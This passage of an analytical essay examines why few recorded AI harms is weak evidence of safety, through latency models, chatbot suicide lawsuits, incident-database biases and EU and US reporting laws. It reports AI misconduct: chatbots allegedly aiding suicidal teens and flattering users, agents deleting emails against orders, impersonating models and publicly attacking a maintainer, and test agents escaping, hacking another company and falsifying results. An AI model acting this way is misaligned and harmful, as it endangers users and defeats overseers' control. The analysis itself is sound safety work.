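To calculate how many, suppose that exposure has long been growing at a continuous rate *g*, so that use *s* years ago was e^(−*gs*) times what it is today. A constant share of uses leads to harm, and the latency of each harm follows an exponential distribution with mean *T*. A harm that began *s* years ago has then surfaced with probability 1 − e^(−*s*/*T*). Harms of that age make up a share of the total proportional to *g*e^(−*gs*). Averaging over all ages gives the share that has surfaced:

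∫₀^∞ *g*e^(−*gs*) (1 − e^(−*s*/*T*)) d*s* = 1 − *g*/(*g* + 1/*T*) = 1/(1 + *gT*)

If use triples each year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.1. With a mean latency of two years, the share of harms that have surfaced is 1/3.2, or about 31 percent, so for every harm that has surfaced, about two more have yet to.

| Growth in use | Mean latency 1 month | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
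| 25 percent a year | 98% | 90% | 69% | 47% |
| Doubling each year | 95% | 74% | 42% | 22% |
| Tripling each year | 92% | 65% | 31% | 15% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025 and more than a billion by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). This growth is closest to the top row, but if each person now uses ChatGPT more, total use has grown faster than the number of users.

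The correction can be combined with the detection probability *d*, the chance that a harm enters the record once it is visible. A clean record is then compatible with about 3(1 + *gT*)/*d* harms already under way, instead of 3/*d*. If use triples every year and the latency is two years, that is about 10 harms with perfect reporting (*d* = 1) and about 960 if *d* is 0.01.

The exponential distribution is a fairly optimistic assumption because it implies that many harms surface early. If every harm took exactly two years to surface, the record could contain only harms from use at least two years old. With use tripling each year, that is one ninth of the total, or 11 percent. No other distribution with a two-year mean gives a lower share.

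The formula also overstates the evidence for new models' safety because it assumes a long history. Suppose people have used a model at a steady rate since its release three months ago. If harms take an average of two years to surface, only 6 percent of those under way would have done so. A billion conversations with that model would provide about as much evidence about such harms as 60 million old ones. The weeks of public use that reassured METR could reveal harms that appear within days, but not those that take years.

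### Borrowing a correction from epidemiology

Health agencies have a similar problem with recent deaths, because some reports take months to arrive. They correct for this by studying how long reports took in the past. Suppose an agency normally learns of 40 percent of deaths from a certain cause within one month and 70 percent within two. It knows of 20 deaths from the most recent month and 35 from the month before. It divides each count by the share it expects to have received by now and gets 50 deaths in both months, so the apparent fall came entirely from late reports.

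This correction only raises the upper bound, here from 3 events to 7.5. It can't be used to estimate hidden harm when no incidents have been recorded, because zero divided by 0.4 is still zero.

Allowing for late harms also depends on knowing the distribution of delays. An agency that counts deaths can learn this from deaths that happened long enough ago for all the reports to have arrived, but widely used chatbots are only a few years old. If some of their harms take ten years to surface, nobody has yet been able to observe a delay that long.

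Averaging the delays in the known cases underestimates the true mean, because harms with short latencies surface first. Growth in use makes the underestimate worse. Under the assumptions above, the average latency among harms that have already surfaced is *T*/(1 + *gT*). With a true mean of two years and tripling use, that is seven and a half months. An analyst who put that figure into the formula would conclude that 59 percent of harms had surfaced, when the true share was 31 percent. Epidemiologists had the same problem early in the AIDS epidemic, when the first patients they saw were those who had fallen ill soonest after infection.

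The delay between a harm and its report can also change. Once newspapers have covered one chatbot lawsuit, other families know to look through a dead relative's conversations, and lawyers know how to bring similar cases. Reports may then rise sharply because old harms are surfacing faster, even if the system has become safer.

### From the first conversation to the lawsuit

Lawsuits are a biased sample of harms but are useful here because they include dates. Two of the suits against OpenAI concern teenagers who died by suicide.

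| | Adam Raine, 16, California | Mathias Habib, 15, Lebanon |
|---|---|---|
| Began using ChatGPT | September 2024 | 2023 |
| Told it of suicidal thoughts, according to the suit | By December 2024 | Late March 2026 |
| Died | April 11, 2025 | April 2026 |
| Lawsuit | Filed August 26, 2025 | Announced October 16, 2026 |
| Press coverage | August 26, 2025 | By December 1, 2026 |
| Time from death to public lawsuit | Four and a half months | About six months |

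*Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the complaint by Adam's parents, alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT". The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Neither side disputes that he discussed suicide with ChatGPT, but they disagree about whether the conversations caused his death.

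The complaint also claims that OpenAI's role would have "remained hidden forever" if the family had not searched his devices. That is the plaintiffs' opinion, but it is plausible. Without the search, the death would have stayed in the statistics as a suicide with no connection to AI.

OpenAI may have had warnings much earlier. The parents allege that its moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress. If both accounts are right, software was flagging the messages while nobody was looking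 for users in danger.

In the Habib case, the family suspected something was wrong as soon as they saw a video Mathias had left. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Lebanese security forces began examining his devices, but the family then heard nothing for three months. The suit alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, romanticised death and did not alert anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Lawyers at Tech Justice Law announced the suit in October, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) carried an interview with his father on December 1. By then the suit was one of 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI.

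Delusions may take even longer to surface, since a person who has one doesn't usually recognise it as a harm. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a suit filed in July 2026, in which a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He could sue only after he had come to see the conversations as harmful.

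OpenAI's first warnings about delusions looked like praise. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. In late April, OpenAI released an update and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much, but the March version it restored was also too flattering. In August, OpenAI switched to a less flattering default model. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The count doesn't show how many would have had a crisis anyway.

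The parents who filed *Raine v. OpenAI* blame GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already replaced as ChatGPT's default model by the time they sued. An assessor should therefore date each harm by the conversations that led to it, not by the lawsuit. Otherwise the assessor will count an old model's harms against its successor and record none for the period when the old model was causing them.

Newer models seem to respond better to users in crisis. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 versions of AI systems in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. The newer models did much better when the crisis was obvious, but sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. The test provides good evidence about what the models write, without having to wait for anyone to come to harm, but it can't show what happens to real users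 a year later.

OpenAI has also tried to shorten the delay. It now searches for discussions of suicide and can alert parents if a child appears to be planning self-harm. An alert that works could cut the delay from months to hours and perhaps prevent a death. However, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported in October on a finding that these safeguards had not worked as intended. A parent who relies on them could take the absence of an alert as a sign that the child is safe.

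### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, contains estimates of how many users show signs of trouble in a given week:

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
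| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

If the shares OpenAI estimated in 2025 held for a billion weekly users, 1.5 million people would show signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania, with some people in both groups. But OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

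These figures estimate prevalence, meaning how common a condition is among users at a given time. They can't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many people were already suicidal or psychotic before they opened the app, and some opened it for that reason. As with the bleeds among warfarin users, estimating the chatbot's effect would require comparing its users with similar people who did not use it.

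A small effect on suicide would be very hard to see. Suppose 10 in 100,000 users die by suicide each year, which is close to the worldwide rate. That makes 80,000 deaths a year among a chatbot's 800 million users, even if the chatbot has no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1 percent, it would cause or prevent 800 deaths a year, but the yearly total would look much the same.

The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's method wrongly identified 0.05 percent of healthy users as showing signs of psychosis or mania, those false positives would account for most of the 0.07 percent. The method must also miss some people. In a separate post, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. The clinicians it consulted agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

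A weekly figure also doesn't show how long signs of psychosis or mania last. If the same 560,000 people show them all year, they may be a fairly stable group of ChatGPT users with long-term illness. If different people show them each week, the yearly total could be in the tens of millions. OpenAI would have to follow individual users over time to find out which is closer to the truth and whether those users got better or worse.

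### Studies that follow users over time

A few studies have followed users for weeks or longer. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and that talking to the chatbot by voice made no difference. Heavy use may have made people feel worse, or people who already felt bad may have used ChatGPT more.

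*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with an AI predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This is consistent with harm that accumulates over time. But the chatbot may not be the cause, because someone who is losing touch with friends for another reason may also turn to one and feel worse as the months pass.

Random assignment removes this ambiguity. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, across the 183 participants, chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. It also reports that, four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more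 habit-forming than the chatbot.

This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots quickly make the average user lonelier, but it is much weaker evidence about smaller effects. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and less for anything smaller. Rare harms are even harder to detect. Even if none of the 90 or so chatbot users had come to serious harm, the risk could still be as high as about 3 percent by the rule of three.

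The trial was also too short for slow harms. If a harm's latency follows the exponential distribution above with a mean of two years, fewer than 3 percent of cases would appear within 21 days.

The average may also hide opposite effects. Participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their interactions with other people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* raises the possibility that companions act as a lifeline for students in acute distress. A chatbot could help many such students and make a few dangerously dependent while the average change in loneliness stayed close to zero.

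A two-year trial with thousands of participants would be better but hard to run. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so many in the comparison group would probably start using a chatbot before the trial ended. The developer would also have replaced the model several times by then, so researchers would have a good estimate only for a model no longer in use.

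## Reading incident databases, press reports and lawsuits

People outside an AI company can rarely read its logs or follow its users for years, but they can search incident databases, the press and court records for known harms. If they find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how harms get into these sources.

### How three databases take in cases

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as an attempt to copy aviation's shared accident records, its founder recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). Volunteers send in reports, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. An entry requires only an "alleged" harm or near harm and a plausible argument that it happened, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). In March 2025 they found 962 incidents in the database, each with 1 to 58 reports.

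The OECD's monitor uses software to find and classify events, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The threshold for inclusion can be low, as when a model classed the funding of AI-enabled weapons as a hazard because the weapons could plausibly injure someone.

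A third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), covers controversies as well as incidents. Like the AI Incident Database, it takes public submissions that editors review. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the records of both databases and counted 2,872 separate incidents between 2016 and early September 2026.

| Database | Who selects the cases | What it counts | Latest total |
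|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers, then editors | Alleged harms and near harms | Numbering reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Software | Incidents and hazards, labelled separately | About 19,660 on December 5, 2026 |
| AIAAIC | The public, then editors | Incidents and controversies | Included in the merged count of 2,872 |

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University figures in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports 148 new entries from May to July 2026, compared with 108 from November to January in Atherton's previous winter roundup. The OECD's total grew much faster, from about 18,935 on November 10 to about 19,660 on December 5. It added about 725 incidents and hazards in 25 days, twice as many entries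 as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The gap comes from the two organisations' methods, since both were tracking AI incidents worldwide.

### What gets a harm into the news

Journalists favour what is new. A customer-service chatbot that invented a refund policy for Air Canada made international news, but the thousandth similar case probably won't. Interest also fades. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that some of its 14 themes were getting a declining share of coverage. Coverage of a harm may decline because developers have fixed the problem or because editors have lost interest, and the count of reported incidents falls in both cases.

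Famous companies get more attention. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents involving companies listed in the United States. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76 percent of them. Some of this concentration is real, since these companies have billions of users. But a reporter is also far more likely to write about a mistake by Google than the same mistake by a small supplier of hiring software.

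Language also affects which incidents are recorded. The OECD draws on what it calls reputable international outlets, and most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles they happen to read, though some search in other languages with translation software. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. Some cases from elsewhere are included, such as changes to Google's search that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. But the victims in that case were journalists, who are unusually well placed to publicise a harm.

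A celebrity whose face appears in a fraudulent advertisement can alert millions of followers, but most victims are less visible, and the man on warfarin may not even know that he has anything to report. Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that harmed organisations get more substantial responses than harmed individual users.

Sudden harms are easier to report than gradual ones because they have a date and a place. Only 169 of the 1,901 incidents were harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation or damage to the supply of reliable news, while 796 were system failures. Harms to society may actually be rarer, but reporters also have no event to write about when the quality of news declines slowly. Even recorded harms can take a long time to appear. Where both dates were known, the median gap between the start of the harm and the date under which a database listed it was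 117 days, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 485 days.

Companies could fill some of these gaps, but they seldom do. Richards and colleagues found a formal response from a developer, deployer or other responsible party for only 48 of the 962 incidents. McGregor blames the law, because a company that writes a frank account of a harm may have to hand it to a plaintiff's lawyers. Many companies therefore collect bug reports and user complaints without calling anything an incident. When such a company says it knows of no incidents, an assessor should ask to see the complaints.

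### What gets a harm into court

A lawsuit needs a plaintiff who knows about the harm and can name a defendant. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that damage to the public at large rarely gives any individual a claim. The plaintiff must also prove causation, which OpenAI disputes even in cases where the family suing has the full conversations. A plaintiff who has deleted the chat has much less evidence.

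Small losses are also less likely to lead to lawsuits, because a user who lost 300 dollars through bad advice would spend more on a lawyer than the case is worth. In contrast, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect that wrongful-death suits against AI companies could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, because the defendants are rich and many of the dead were young.

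Some disputes never reach a public court. If a contract requires customers to use a private arbitrator, there may be no public complaint for a researcher to find. A family that settles confidentially before filing suit also leaves no court record. If the family settles after filing, the allegations stay public, but no court decides whether they were true.

Counts of lawsuits also depend heavily on definitions. Trout and colleagues found 217 cases involving generative AI or similar systems among 415 entries in a George Washington University database. Plaintiffs filed 173 of these cases between 2023 and 2025. Yet the same paper cites a press report that American consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025 alone. The smaller count also includes copyright disputes in which nobody was injured, because the search terms included the names of training datasets.

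### Counting too much

Public records can overcount incidents too. For their study of chatbots and suicidal users, Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD monitor's American cases and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three cases involving four people remained. One reason for the duplicates is that the monitor's software looks for related articles only within a four-day window, so a death, the lawsuit and the trial can become separate entries.

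The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for the same year. Six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three described many users. The entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 people or conversations, nearly all of them in two of the entries about many users. The number of entries therefore doesn't show how many people were affected.

Many entries are also unproven, because the database accepts alleged harms. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise counted harms alleged in lawsuits. Including allegations is sensible for a list of things to investigate, but it would be wrong to present the total as a count of confirmed harms.

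Publicity can also bring many old harms to light at once. McGregor describes a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction while roughly 2,000 other suits awaited the outcome.

None of these errors makes up for missing harms. A database that counts one suicide three times still has no record of the man's bleed.

### Apparent scheming in posts on X

Researchers can also look for incidents that never made the news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for signs that AI systems had schemed, meaning that they had covertly pursued goals their users or developers did not want. The search covered October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 and went through four stages:

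1. Software collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with either scheming or a reaction such as shock, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read the posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts at least 5, the score for clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour that an ordinary mistake explained less well.
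4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The highest score, an 8, went to a case involving matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". In other cases, an agent deleted hundreds of emails while its user was telling it to stop, and another agent pretended for seven hours to be a different model.

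These examples are good evidence that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories. The total of 698 is less reliable. Three quarters of the incidents got a 5, the lowest qualifying score, and an incident could qualify without any concealment. The researchers tested Opus on 52 posts, where it agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But a test on 52 selected posts can't detect a small error rate across 183,420. If Opus wrongly gave a 5 to one harmless post in 400, about 460 of the 895 would be false alarms. Some screenshots may be fakes, and an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions.

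Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and posts about AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so general chatter about AI doesn't explain the rise. Greater use of agents might explain it, since developers released several new ones during those months, but nobody knows how many agent runs the posts came from. Users may also have become better at documenting what they saw.

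Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their cases. This fits the database's totals, which grew by 108 entries of all kinds from November to January. Most of the cases on X did little lasting damage, so news editors had no reason to cover them. The people who posted them used X, recognised something odd and were free to share a screenshot. An engineer at a bank who saw the same behaviour would probably have had to keep quiet.

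### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States must warn investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether these warnings cover the harms that AI systems later cause. They pooled 9,001 incidents from the three databases and collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and a human coder who checked a sample of each mostly agreed with the classifications.

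For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare a company's filings from before and after the event:

| When the filings mentioned that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon named no AI harm in its annual reports before and after the accident. Overall, company filings covered the type of risk behind 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to society.

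Even counting half as covered is generous, because vague warnings qualified. For example, Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about its Bing chatbot's false answers. The companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7 percent) in any filing.

The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company never mentioned fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Companies don't seem to have started mentioning these risks because of their own incidents. Of the 972 times a company began to mention a new type of risk, only 6 percent came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most followed the release of ChatGPT, when AI warnings spread through the whole market.

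Every incident in the study had already reached a public database, so the 1.7 percent measures how often companies told investors about events that outsiders could already find, and is not a value of *d*. A company has even less reason to disclose an event that nobody outside knows about. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Leaving an incident out of a filing may also be legal, since a single injury can be too small to matter to investors in a very large company. An assessor who finds no AI incidents in a company's filings has therefore learned almost nothing about whether any occurred.

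### Have incidents per unit of use fallen?

Trout and colleagues report a more encouraging result for the safety record, from an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that combined four measures of incidents into one index and five measures of use into another. The incident index draws on the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and separate figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The use index covers users, messages, computation and business spending.

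From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 times its initial level and the use index to 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of use thus fell to about 20 percent of their 2023 level. When the analysts left out any one measure, the result stayed between 11 and 31 percent.

This is a fall in *recorded* incidents, which depend on both the true rate of harm and *d*. If the true rate did not change, *d* must have fallen by a factor of five in two years, for instance from 5 percent to 1 percent. That drop is large but not absurd. Journalists and volunteers did not have 19 times as many hours in 2025 as in 2023. If they had covered the same number of AI failures each year, the recorded rate would have fallen by 95 percent even if AI had become no safer. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting heavily outweighs the extra reports that public attention brings.

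Leaving out one measure at a time can't remove a bias that the press and the courts share. The ratio rose sharply when the analysts dropped both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, but that test is nearly useless because several company figures for 2023 are missing.

The company figures can also rise without any increase in misuse, because a developer that gets better at finding misuse bans more accounts. This raises the incident index, so the true improvement on this measure could be larger than it looks. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about an eighth.

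The use index has problems too. Newer models use far more computation per answer. Google also now runs AI on ordinary searches, and adding billions of these low-risk uses would lower the average incident rate without making any risky use safer.

Some improvement is still likely, because the estimate by Mengesha and colleagues for suicidal users, which does not rely on press counts, also showed a falling share of bad conversations. But the figure of 80 percent is too uncertain to use in a safety argument. The figure also gives fatal and trivial incidents equal weight, and Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are getting larger.

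### Estimating what both lists missed

When two lists cover the same kind of incident, researchers can use their overlap to make a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of fish populations. They mark a first catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose list A has 300 incidents, list B has 200, and 60 are on both. List B has caught 60 of A's 300 incidents, or 20 percent. If B also catches 20 percent of all incidents, its 200 must be a fifth of the total:

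*N* = 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 440 different incidents, so about 560 of the estimated 1,000 are on neither. Allowing only for chance, the 95 percent range for the total is roughly 810 to 1,190.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Incident databases break this assumption because they read the same newspapers. In the following invented example, the true total is 5,000, and the press covers 200 of the incidents widely and the rest hardly at all:

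| | All incidents | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered | 200 | 140 | 80 | 56 |
| Barely covered | 4,800 | 160 | 120 | 4 |
| Total | 5,000 | 300 | 200 | 60 |

An analyst who sees only the two lists gets the same three numbers as before and again estimates 1,000, a fifth of the true total. Nearly all the overlap comes from the famous cases, so each list looks far more complete than it is. The analyst would estimate *d* for list A as 60/200, or 30 percent, when it is really 6 percent. By the 3/*d* rule, a clean record on that list would then seem compatible with 10 events of a similar kind instead of 50.

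Errors in matching can instead push the estimate up. If the analyst failed to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the lists described them differently, the estimate would rise to 1,500. Allmendinger and colleagues set their software to keep records apart when a match was uncertain. This sensibly avoided erasing incidents, but it would inflate an estimate of this kind.

Some harms have no chance of appearing on either list. If another 100,000 people received bad medical advice and never connected it with their illness, the three numbers and the estimate would stay the same. The method counts only the incidents its sources could have caught. More press-based lists would not help, but a list from hospitals or insurers might, because it would depend on different people noticing different things.

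Capture–recapture also can't turn a clean record into an estimate. If both lists are empty, the formula gives 0/0.

### Sound uses of public records

One well-documented incident refutes a claim that something has never happened, even if it comes from a biased source. A count of reported incidents, with duplicates removed and allegations checked, gives a minimum for how many occurred. Public cases also help developers decide what to test and what to search for in old logs. For example, any developer of agents could search its logs for cases like that of the agent that ignored its user's orders to stop.

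Comparisons over time need more care. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can be more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out. This holds only if the share of incidents that reach the press stays the same, but that share can change as novelty wears off and lawsuits prompt more lawsuits. Ranking companies by their number of entries is even less reliable, because that number also depends on how well known and how large each company is.

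Public cases can also test a developer's own monitoring. An assessor could take 40 verified incidents involving the developer's products and count how many were in its internal file before they became public. If 12 were, the developer's *d* for newsworthy incidents is about 30 percent. It may be lower for harms that no reporter would notice, so the assessor should not apply the 30 percent estimate to them without further evidence.

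## Checking what the law requires to be reported

An empty official register may be no better as evidence of safety than an empty incident database, even though a company can be legally required to report a harm that a newspaper could ignore. The legal duty covers only certain events and usually starts only when the company knows about them.

Most of these laws are new. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will take effect at the start of 2027.

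### Two duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider (the company that supplies the system) must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the amended text, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the organisation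 using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete first report. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault.

The start date of this duty is hard to determine. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives the same date for products such as toys and medical devices. But in July the EU amended the Act. The new regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for products. The duty has therefore formally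 begun, but the rules that determine who must report do not apply yet, so for now an empty Article 73 register is almost no evidence that deployed AI is safe.

The reporting requirements will have gaps even after 2028. The Act will apply to a high-risk system sold before those dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The provider of a hiring tool sold to private employers in 2026 might therefore never have to report an incident if the tool isn't redesigned. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because separate rules on devices cover injuries. Someone looking for reports of patients harmed by diagnostic AI would have to ask the device regulators.

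Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, and the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover Article 55 reports.

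Companies can sign a Code of Practice that spells out how to meet these obligations. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the Code mentions near misses three times, although the Act never does. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and may have to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model after a near miss, but they do not have to report the near miss itself. The AI Office could therefore have no incident reports from a company whose own records describe dozens of near misses.

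### Three American states with one definition

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models, roughly the largest and most expensive to train, to report "critical safety incidents". All three define the term identically, with four categories (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

Three of the categories require actual harm. Two cover death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or by loss of control of a model. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially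 increased catastrophic risk.

According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), California allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena found that the laws require reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary.

The fines differ much more than the deadlines. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* puts the European maximum at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

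| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models |
| Who receives the report | National authorities, or usually the AI Office if one company made both model and system | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A state agency |
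| Reportable event | Serious incident, as the Act defines it | Serious incident, as the Act defines it | Critical safety incident, in one of four categories |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Without undue delay | California 15 days or 24 hours; New York and Illinois 72 hours |
| Near misses | Not reportable | Not reportable, but signatories of the Code must consider them | Reportable only if they meet the deception test |
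| Testing and internal use | Mainly covers systems already on the market | Disputed | Covered, apart from deception that a test was designed to elicit |
| Publicity | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | California must publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 3% of turnover | $1 million for a first violation in California and New York |

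### The Hugging Face intrusion under each law

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. The incident was serious enough to belong in an official register, but GovAI reports that California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions in July, when little was public, and thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. METR and Redwood Research later found that agents had deliberately falsified results, which makes deception easier to argue. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and a lawyer could dispute whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

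The exception for elicited behaviour probably would not have helped OpenAI. Its test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that anyone had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The agents took code, but the financial damage was limited, and it would take a long and speculative chain of events for the theft to lead to mass injury or a billion dollars in losses. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so they would presumably have led to the same result had they been in force.

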